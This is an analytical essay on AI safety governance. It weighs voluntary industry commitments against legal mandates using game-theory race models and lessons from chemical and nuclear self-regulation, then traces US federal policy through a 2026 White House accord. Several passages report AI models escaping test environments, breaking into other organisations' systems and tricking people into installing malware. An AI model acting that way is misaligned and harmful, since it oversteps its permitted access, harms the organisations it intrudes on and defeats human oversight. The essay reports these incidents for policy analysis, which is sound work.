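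Supporters of regulation sometimes claim that it would speed up the use of AI by increasing people's trust in it. Beier and MacCarthy (2026) write in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that only swift legislation can restore Americans' trust. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54% of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent evaluation would build confidence. The survey measured attitudes, so it doesn't show that people would use AI more if a law required outside testing.

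Events in Washington suggest that companies may not move fastest without a statute. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, in June 2026 federal officials in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives then told Politico this improvised oversight did more damage than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives had an interest in saying so, but companies can plan around a published rule more easily than around improvised decisions.

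There is more evidence on whether regulators can acquire the expertise. The US Food and Drug Administration had authorised over 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, and Rost rates its accountability as strong. It also has a procedure for devices that change after approval, which partly answers the International Center for Law & Economics' complaint that the agency's approval process suits only products that don't change. The agency's record shows that officials can learn to judge AI, but most of these devices do one narrow job and none of them used generative AI, so it doesn't show that officials can judge a frontier model.

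The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already evaluates frontier models. OpenAI and an article in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, both say CAISI has the core expertise to build on. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five laboratories to examine. It adds that a testing requirement would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every release.

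A government could afford to hire fifty researchers at the top salary that Mueller and Yoo mention. They would cost $40 million a year, a fraction of the price of training one leading model. But the government would have to be willing to pay civil servants that much, and to keep doing so when the party in power changed.

### Who should bear the risk of a mistake?

More evidence wouldn't end the whole dispute, because a government can make two kinds of mistake. It can hold back a harmless model, which costs the developer money and may delay a useful drug or a better cancer test. Or it can let a company release a harmful one, in which case much of the damage may fall on people who never used it. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR, in remarks that Duball quotes, that the race between developers drives unsafe decisions and that the American people bear the consequences.

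An example with invented numbers shows why a company and the public may want different things. Suppose six weeks of tests would cost a developer $50 million in lost sales but remove a 1% chance that its model does $10 billion of damage to other people. The tests would prevent $100 million of expected damage, so they are worth their cost. But suppose the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, because victims couldn't trace the cause or because the company would go bankrupt first. Its expected loss without the tests is then $20 million, so it saves money by skipping them.

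If the chance of disaster is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected damage falls to $10 million and the tests cost more than they save. Nobody knows the true chance for a new model, so whoever decides whether to test it risks either paying for tests that aren't worth the money or skipping tests that are.

Koonin gives great weight to the benefits people would lose through delay, while the lawmakers behind several state AI laws put more weight on the possible harm. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) cites as a warning recent cases of AI agents that hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. The American public seems closer to the lawmakers. According to Lawfare, 80 percent of US adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. That answer is easy to give, though,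 because respondents don't have to say how much slower they would accept.

Wheeler is concerned about who writes the rules as well as the size of the risk. "Power does not regulate itself", he writes in *The empty national AI policy framework*, and he thinks democratic institutions should write the rules because they answer to the public. Someone who agrees with him would still want a law even if every company had kept its promises. Mueller and Yoo accept that a technical standard can contain a political choice, such as how much risk of discrimination to tolerate, so they want civil-society groups to help write it. But they also warn against comparing private standards with an ideal regulator that doesn't exist.

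### Which mandates do the arguments rule out?

Most of the arguments for encouragement count against detailed technical mandates and leave simpler ones standing.

| Argument | What it counts against | What it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know more than regulators | Tests and safeguards that officials design | A duty to disclose results and incidents |
| Technology changes faster than statutes | Technical detail in the text of a law | A general duty, with the detail in a document that officials can revise quickly |
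| The science of testing is young | Legal pass marks | A duty to record and report what the tests found |
| Rules burden small firms | Rules that ignore a developer's size | Rules with a size threshold |
| Strict rules could cost a country its lead | Rules that delay training or release | Rules that add paperwork but little delay |
| Companies need to try methods out | One compulsory method | A duty to choose a method and publish it |

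A few arguments go further and oppose any special AI statute. *Law Proofing the Future* offers "a defense of doing less", on the ground that the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case, can already deal with new technology. This doesn't support voluntary promises, because the common law binds companies whether or not they agree to it. The common law also acts mainly after someone has been harmed, which makes it poorly suited to catastrophes. The people suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in have not relied on the common law alone. Duball reports that they also cite a computer-fraud statute, and that they use SB 53 to argue that the model's autonomy is no defence.

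In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) doubts that the United States can currently make mandates work. Congress is slow and divided, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies. He expects self-regulation to take the place of mandates, with legislation backing it up later. His argument depends on the current state of American institutions, so it has little bearing on Europe. Several American states have also already passed laws without waiting for Congress.

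A light duty might also grow into a heavy one. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026), another Cato article, describes how this happened with American stock exchanges. In 1934 Congress let the exchanges largely govern themselves, while a federal commission kept the power to step in, which its chairman called a "shotgun" behind the door. The exchanges' self-regulation had gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the commission much more power over their rules. Frazier thinks some of this growth was justified. For AI, he would let competing private bodies design tests, but have a federal agency control any decision that forces a company to disclose information, punishes it or stops it from releasing a model.

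## When do companies keep voluntary promises?

A promise to test carefully becomes harder to keep when a rival is about to release a similar model. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when a company will keep such a promise anyway. Researchers have also tracked what companies in the chemical, nuclear power and other industries did after they promised to behave better.

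### Two developers and a penalty

Suppose developers A and B have each promised to test their models carefully. Each can keep the promise or cut corners, and neither learns the other's choice in time to respond. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A cuts corners | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for cutting corners, because cutting corners lets it launch first and win customers from B. If B cuts corners, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for cutting corners. A does better by cutting corners in both cases, and so does B. Both therefore cut corners and get 2 each, although they would have had 3 each if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The managers may sincerely prefer that both companies be careful, but a company that is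 careful alone gets 1, the worst result in the table.

If a company caught cutting corners faces a penalty F, and the probability of being caught is p, the expected penalty is p × F. Cutting corners gains a company 1 whatever its rival does, so taking care becomes the best choice when p × F is greater than 1. With a penalty of 3, a quarter chance of being caught gives an expected penalty of 0.75, which is too little, but a half chance gives 1.5, which is enough.

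A bigger penalty can make up for a poor chance of detection, but only up to the amount the company can pay. If outsiders catch one breach in 50, the penalty has to exceed 50 times what the company gains from a breach. Legal penalties can also be too small. California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation would not deter a developer that would lose $50 million in sales by waiting six weeks, even if the developer were certain to be caught.

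### "I will if you will"

A company that breaks a voluntary promise can be penalized without being fined. It may lose customers, staff or the goodwill of officials, if those people find out and care. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified to International Organization for Standardization standards. The firms chose how far to comply based partly on how closely their customers monitored them and what penalties they expected from those customers.

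A rival can also impose the penalty. Suppose companies A and B each promise to be careful as long as the other is. If A cuts corners, it gains 1 unit of benefit now. If B notices, B cuts corners too from then on, and A gets 2 units instead of 3 for each later model. If A expects to release about four more models, without knowing which will be the last, it would lose about 4 units if B noticed. The promise then holds if B has more than a one-in-four chance of noticing.

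A voluntary arrangement between two competing companies fails if neither can see how the other tests its models, however long they expect to compete. It also fails if one company thinks the next model will decide the race, because that company then has no future cooperation to lose. OpenAI's framework partly reflects the need to check, since it requires the company to confirm a rival's lapse before weakening its own safeguards. Anthropic also cited competition when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

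### Heading off a stricter law

Companies may also act voluntarily because they fear a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) starts from the fact that campaigning for a law takes time and money. If companies improve enough on their own, a law is no longer worth that effort, so nobody campaigns for it.

To illustrate this pre-emption with invented numbers, suppose a strict law would be worth 30 to the public and a campaign for it would cost 10, leaving a net gain of 20. If companies voluntarily take measures worth 21, the law would add only 9, which is less than the campaign would cost. The public ends up with 21 instead of 20, and the companies avoid a stricter law, so pre-emption can benefit both sides. But companies can offer less when a law is harder to pass. If the campaign would cost 25, measures worth slightly more than 5 would be enough to prevent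 it.

Maxwell and colleagues tested whether the threat of regulation leads companies to release fewer toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as an indirect measure of that threat, and found that companies cut their releases more where membership was higher. Places with many conservationists may also have stricter local officials or more demanding customers, which could also explain the cuts.

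Companies also have to keep their promises after campaigners stop pressing them. A chemical company that has installed equipment to clean its exhaust gases has already paid for it, and may save little by removing it. But an AI company can delete a paragraph from its safety framework with almost no effort, so the threat of a law has to last longer to have the same effect.

A government may also choose a voluntary agreement because it can't pass anything stronger. In *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Lyon (2000) modelled agreements in which officials offer modest technical help and good publicity to companies that meet environmental goals. Earlier papers had treated these agreements as a low-cost way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. In Lyon's model, they can instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax, in which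 case companies have little threat of regulation to pre-empt. If Gavoor is right that Congress is too slow and divided to legislate, the White House accord may be this kind of agreement.

### A race with one winner

In the two-developer game, a company gets something even if it comes second. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models a race in which only the first team to build a very powerful AI succeeds. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, finishes first.

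The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety slightly is more likely to win, and it gains more when μ is smaller. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which are one in n with n teams. These effects balance at a safety level of μ/(e × n), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, each team chooses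 a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

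More teams usually make the race more dangerous. Less enmity between teams always makes it safer, and so does skill counting for much more than cutting corners, as in the bottom row. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information increased the danger. For example, when every team knows every other team's capability, the leader takes risks if a rival is close behind.

This is compatible with the earlier point that companies need to check on each other, because the information that makes this race dangerous is about capability, while "I will if you will" promises depend on information about safety. The safest arrangement might let companies inspect each other's precautions without learning how close anyone is to the next big advance. AI companies tend to do the opposite, advertising their models' test scores and keeping many details of their safety work private.

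The percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model run a single race and cannot punish each other. Armstrong and colleagues suggest, however, that real teams could reduce the danger by building trust, merging or agreeing on common aims.

### Free to join, but bound afterwards

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which teams can make binding promises. Two teams compete for a large prize over about 100 rounds. A safe team gives up some of its payoff in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team gives up nothing and, in the main example, moves at speed 1.5, but it loses everything it has earned if a disaster happens.

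Two unsafe teams finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better than the safe pair if the risk of losing their winnings in a disaster is below one in three. When the risk is above about 78%, teams choose safety without any pressure. Between those figures, both teams would do better if both were safe, but each tends to cut corners.

Punishing every unsafe team helps in this middle range. When the risk is low, it discourages gambles worth taking, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only dangerous gambles, but it would need to know the risk in advance.

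Han and colleagues instead let each team decide whether to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both teams agree. If one then cheats, the other team or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Punishing a partner may also slow the team that does it. A team that openly refuses to commit can take risks without being punished.

In a simulation of 100 competitors who tended to copy whoever was doing better, most openly cut corners on safety when the risk was low. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to commit to safety, act safely with partners who also committed, punish those who broke the commitment, and cut corners with anyone who refused to commit. At higher risks, most acted safely without a commitment. Where punishment was inefficient, some promised to be safe and then cheated.

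This supports voluntary promises that a company is free to refuse but can't break without a penalty. Such promises are closer to contracts than to the White House accord, which has no announced means of enforcement.

The model also leaves out harm to bystanders. In a disaster, the unsafe developer only loses its winnings, so a 30% risk can count as worth taking. Including this harm would shrink the range in which cutting corners on safety is a good idea and weaken the case for letting developers opt out.

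### Promises without penalties in the chemical industry

In October 1989 the American chemical industry's main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created a large voluntary programme called Responsible Care. The association required all its members to join, but the programme had no formal penalties. Favourable public opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, a decade in which an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies.

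Responsible Care had six codes containing over 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but never did so for failing to meet the requirements.

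In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using emissions reports from a federal inventory. The reports covered 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of business.

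Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger and better known than other chemical firms, and to pollute more for their size and type of business. They didn't improve faster than non-members. In King and Lenox's firm-level estimates, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, while members' rose by about 2 percentage points.

The evidence suggests that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster than other firms, but it doesn't prove that the programme made them worse. Members improved more slowly in one kind of statistical analysis, but the difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That stricter method relies mainly on the few firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members.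 The analyses of relative improvement each explained only 5–7% of the variation between firms or facilities.

King and Lenox suggest that a shared standard can work as a "smoke screen". Without a shared standard, each firm would respond to public pressure differently, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. When every member claims the same standard, outsiders can find it harder to tell dirty firms from cleaner ones. The members were also protecting the industry's reputation, which they could do by changing public opinion as well as by polluting less.

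The industry later tightened its rules. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry as saying, in reply to the research, that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a compulsory security programme with third-party checks. Lenox told the newspaper that the industry as a whole had become cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, had fallen by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied.

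### Other environmental programmes

A company can look good in any voluntary programme, not just Responsible Care, by joining when it was about to improve anyway. For example, if a factory has ordered a furnace that will cut its emissions by 20% and signs a pledge before the furnace arrives, the pledge may get credit for the cut. Governments rarely choose at random which companies may join, and Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih (2006), in *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US*, note how difficult it is to evaluate a programme without a randomised experiment.

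Morgenstern and Pizer worked with other experts on case studies of seven programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, including an American programme on toxic chemicals, Britain's Climate Change Agreements and a voluntary plan by Keidanren, the Japanese business federation. In *Reality Check*, Morgenstern wrote that most had positive results, but that the gains were small compared with the effects of existing trends and forces such as higher energy prices. Companies could quickly run out of cheap improvements. In *The Effectiveness of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that deep cuts in pollution require mandatory programmes.

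A separate review by Darnall and Sides was gloomier. They combined nine studies from 1999 to 2007, according to Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008), and found that some companies took credit for joining programmes without following the goals. Darnall also suspected that the goals were too weak, and that some companies outside the programmes had set themselves harder ones. Coglianese and Nash were similarly critical of Performance Track, a voluntary programme run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. In The Regulatory Review's *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* (2014), they urged agencies to recognise the "severe limits" of such programmes.

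These programmes differ in their goals and members, so their results don't give a single figure for how well voluntary promises work. But the two-developer game would predict modest gains when companies face little penalty, because they would make only the changes that cost them almost nothing.

Regulators also influence whether companies keep their promises. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had committed to police themselves under the Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment, which doesn't fit the simple penalty game well. Perhaps plants that commit only under threat do just enough to remove it.

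Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Self-regulation therefore worked worst for the companies that most needed to change. Short and Toffel concluded that it could not replace enforcement that deters violations.

### The nuclear operators

The best-known success followed the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and raise standards. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's account based on well over 100 interviews, describes "appalling" safety practices before the accident and a surprisingly successful transformation after it.

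INPO's inspectors assess every American nuclear plant every two years, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Competing companies also help each other. After a reactor operator at Entergy's River Bend plant asked for advice, a manager from Exelon spent a week there with his superiors' support.

Joining INPO was voluntary in theory, but operators had strong reasons to do it. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that the American law on nuclear accidents had in effect made the plants insure each other, so a bad operator could cost the rest a great deal of money. He adds that a plant could hardly get insurance if it refused INPO's inspections. Refusing could therefore make it nearly impossible to run a plant.

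The government also backed INPO. King and Lenox report that the institute twice disclosed its assessment of a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission could then carry out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox use Rees's description of the commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The government had also reduced economic competition between operators, so each had less to gain by spending less on safety than the others.

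INPO inspects every American nuclear plant, so its members can't be compared with domestic plants outside the system. Rees could ask people in the industry what had changed, but interviews can't separate the institute's effect from the effects of new regulations, better training or fear after the accident. Safety improved greatly under self-regulation, but the case is only weak evidence of how much of the improvement self-regulation caused.

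### What these cases mean for AI

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says the more effective programmes have outside pressure, such as a campaign group or the threat of a law, impartial checks, often by third parties, and a way to discuss and change the rules. INPO had the pressure and the checks from early on, while Responsible Care began without outside checks and was unwilling to expel members.

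King and Lenox point out that competition law often limits how trade associations can punish their members, because rival companies could use the penalties to form a cartel. A regulator or an independent certifier may therefore have to impose the penalties, an arrangement that some writers on AI want to copy from finance.

A shared reputation can also lead companies to cooperate. Nash found that trade associations had adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public considered unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. The chemical companies cooperated because people blamed all of them for one company's accident. AI companies might do the same if they expected an accident at one firm to lead to a strict law for all of them. But an accident could also lead the firm's customers to switch to its rivals, which would then have less reason to help it improve.

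The leading frontier AI companies are probably few enough to form a club like the nuclear operators', but they compete much harder than those operators did. If a developer believes that the first company to build a much better model will stay ahead, it has more to gain from cutting corners, so holding it to its promises takes a larger expected penalty.

Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether AI companies kept their promises. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other firms because a law required both to report their emissions. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI has no common measure of danger like pounds of toxic chemicals, and too few frontier developers for a similar statistical comparison. A law that required every developer to report the same facts, whether or not it had made any promises, would make voluntary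 commitments easier to check.

AI also changes faster than nuclear power. An inspection every two years suits a nuclear plant that runs for decades, but an AI company may release several models between visits and may need to test and repair its safeguards again for each one.

Han and colleagues also contrast AI with vaccines. A company racing to sell a vaccine must first show the authorities evidence that the vaccine is safe, so careless testing can make it lose the race. In most cases, an AI developer can release its model and start earning money without anyone's approval, and any penalty for breaking a safety promise comes later.

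## What has the United States government asked of AI companies?

Since July 2023 the US government has mostly asked frontier developers to work safely rather than required them to. The main exception was a legal duty to report on their largest models, which President Biden imposed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked less than fifteen months later. With Congress unable to agree on a law, both presidents have relied on voluntary promises from companies and on executive orders, which the next president can cancel.

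### Eight promises in 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first set of promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. Nvidia was among the eight companies that joined them in September. The White House list has eight commitments:

1. Test models for dangerous abilities, using people inside and outside the company.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments.
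3. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and disloyal staff.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with a watermark.
6. Publish reports on what models can do and where they fail.
7. Prioritise research on social risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

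Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. It is easy to see whether a company has published a report on a new model, but there is no clear point at which it has given research on discrimination enough priority. Even the promise to publish left room for judgement, because companies had to disclose tests of dangerous abilities only as far as was responsible.

The limit on scope also left a gap. If a company with a leading model released a smaller one that was unusually good at hacking, the promise to red-team would not cover it, because the new model would not be more powerful overall than the company's best.

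The White House described the list as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". Under one clause, the promises remain in force until regulation replaces them. No such federal regulation exists, so the clause still applies, though companies have kept to the list unevenly. But the clause only states an intention, so a company that dropped a promise early would not break any rule.

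### A duty to report

On October 30, 2023, three months after the first promises, Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It legally required companies to tell the government when they were training a very large model, how they protected its weights, and what their red-team tests found. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defence.

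The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. California later used the same 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53.

The order let officials check part of the 2023 list. A company that had promised to red-team its models now had to report the results to the government. But the order didn't require the results to meet any standard, so a company could report alarming results and still release the model.

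Officials also kept asking for voluntary help. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. A month later, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made companies report every quarter, but had not finalized it when Trump returned to office.

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. Because a president had created the order's requirements alone, his successor could remove them as easily as a company can drop a promise.

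### The AI Action Plan and the fight over state laws

Three days later, Trump ordered officials to write a plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The resulting *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, recommended more than 90 federal actions. Most were meant to speed up development, build data centres and power supplies, or sell American AI abroad.

The plan relied on developers' cooperation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It gave this job to the AI Safety Institute, which the administration had renamed CAISI. The plan also recommended requiring research institutions with federal funding to order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen for dangerous sequences. Both measures address the risk that someone uses AI to help make a biological weapon, but only the research institutions would have faced a requirement, which the government could attach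 to their grants.

The plan also recommended steering federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI rules. By then, supporters of overriding state AI rules with federal law, known as preemption, had already tried to do so through Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove that provision. Another attempt to override state rules, through the annual defence bill, failed in December.

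Trump then acted without Congress. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, he told the Justice Department to set up a team to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order did not cancel any state law, because a president has no power to do that alone. In March 2026 the White House published recommendations in which it again asked Congress to override state AI laws.

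Congress still had not agreed to one by the end of September 2026. Duball described Congress then as being at an impasse and reported that state legislatures were still filling the gap. Most of the new state bills covered narrower subjects, such as chatbots and automated decisions. California's frontier law remained in force.

The administration's campaign to override state AI laws was its clearest attempt to use federal law in AI policy, and it aimed to remove requirements. An override would make sense as part of a national law that set its own standards. Without those standards, it would leave frontier developers with voluntary promises to the federal government and no state rules to back them up.

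### Thirty days before release

In June 2026 the administration went further, issuing an executive order that asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. This could give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no authority to approve or block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explained.

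A company could therefore refuse without breaking the law, but it can find that hard if it needs government contracts or help against foreign hackers. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, officials also intervened in releases by Anthropic and OpenAI in the same month. Informal pressure can work faster than a statute, but outsiders can't tell whether officials treat all companies alike.

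### The White House accord

The accord of September 29, 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents in which AI models broke into computer systems. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

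The administration responded with another voluntary agreement. Vice President Vance said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

News reports gave the agreement two names. Duball called it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" is the better choice for an official name. Mascellino and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, both used it for the document that Trump published, and the White House wrote of "the Accord" in December. The term "super intelligence" comes from an order Trump gave on the day of the signing. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he ordered the government to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with it.

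Reports also differ on whether xAI or SpaceX signed. Elon Musk signed, and the September reports listed his AI company, xAI. But SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, and the White House named SpaceX in its December statement, so SpaceX is the better name for the signatory. xAI is the part of SpaceX that develops models.

The other five signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both had joined the 2023 commitments. Their absence matters because both build their own models and rent out the computers that other companies use to train and run theirs.

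The text fills one page, with the signatures on another. Mascellino describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and how well they follow their developers' intentions, during training as well as in use. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
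2. **An internal checking team.** Other staff check that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **An independent board committee.** Some of the company's directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that problems are fixed.

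If a model escapes from its test environment, the first layer should detect the escape. If it doesn't, the internal team should find out why, and the auditor should catch the fault if the team misses it too. The committee should then make the managers repair it, even if that delays a product. Each layer helps only if the people in it are willing to contradict those in the layer before.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and good practice. They accepted that the measures might later become law, but committed to them whether or not that happens.

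Besides calling the accord "morally binding", Trump compared it to "a constitution", according to Basu. A constitution normally gives someone the power to act when others break it, but the accord has no announced enforcer. Trump did promise to catch people who misuse AI, and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to do it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies that deceive consumers and so might have had grounds to act if a company broke a public promise.

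The signatories and officials disagreed about how much the accord had settled. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both called it "a start".

### The task force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

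*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Counted from that date, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological research that could be misused, and the control of models.

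The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Despite this wording, a task force can't fine a company for not reporting incidents unless a law gives it that power.

The accord itself had no dates. The six companies agreed on some when they met the task force on December 3, 2026, and Stan set them out:

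| Date | What each company should do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people it has, and whether they can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the audit ends |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the last controls must be working |
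| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | What happens if the committee doesn't meet |

These steps are small enough for a company to finish in two months, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether the company has hired an auditor by December 31. But a company could hire one on the last day, agree to a two-year audit, and still meet the deadline. By the time the auditor finished, the company might have replaced every model the audit covered.

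The last step is weaker than the others. Under the White House statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the companies "will aim" to hold the board meeting, so a company that tries and fails has still kept its commitment. The administration has not set a penalty for missing any of the dates. The announced steps also do not set a deadline for fixing problems that an auditor finds or require publication of the findings.

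### The two agreements compared

The five questions from the start show how federal requests changed between 2023 and 2026.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the content? | Officials and companies agree on the promises, and each company designs its own tests | Officials and companies agree on the layers, and each company sets its own internal standards |
| Whom does it cover? | Fifteen companies, for models more powerful than their own best | Six companies, for frontier models in training and in use |
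| Who checks? | Outside experts help to test models, but nobody has the job of checking whether companies keep their promises | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
| What follows a breach? | No stated penalty | No announced penalty |
| Who may change the text? | No set procedure, though companies intend to keep the promises until regulation arrives | No announced procedure, though the signatories accept that laws may follow |

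The biggest improvement is that companies promised in 2026 to let outsiders look for faults in the companies' own controls, which is closer to what an inspector does than the testing of models they agreed to in 2023. The 2026 accord also covers unreleased models, which is important after a summer in which models broke into other systems during tests.

However, the public may learn less under the accord than under the 2023 list. The list included a promise to publish reports on new models, including their safety tests, while the accord has the auditor report to a committee of the company's own board. The accord's four layers also leave out watermarks, discrimination and the theft of model weights. Companies that signed both texts still have their older promises on these subjects, but SpaceX signed only the accord.

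### Did the companies' own practices become federal policy?

Much of the 2023 list was already practice at some companies. OpenAI had hired outside experts to red-team GPT-4 and published a report on the model's risks in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House it would do both. Companies could keep their promise to offer rewards by adding AI to their "existing bug bounty programs", which pay people who find security flaws. Companies were also asked to protect unreleased model weights from insiders to the same standard as their most valuable trade secrets.

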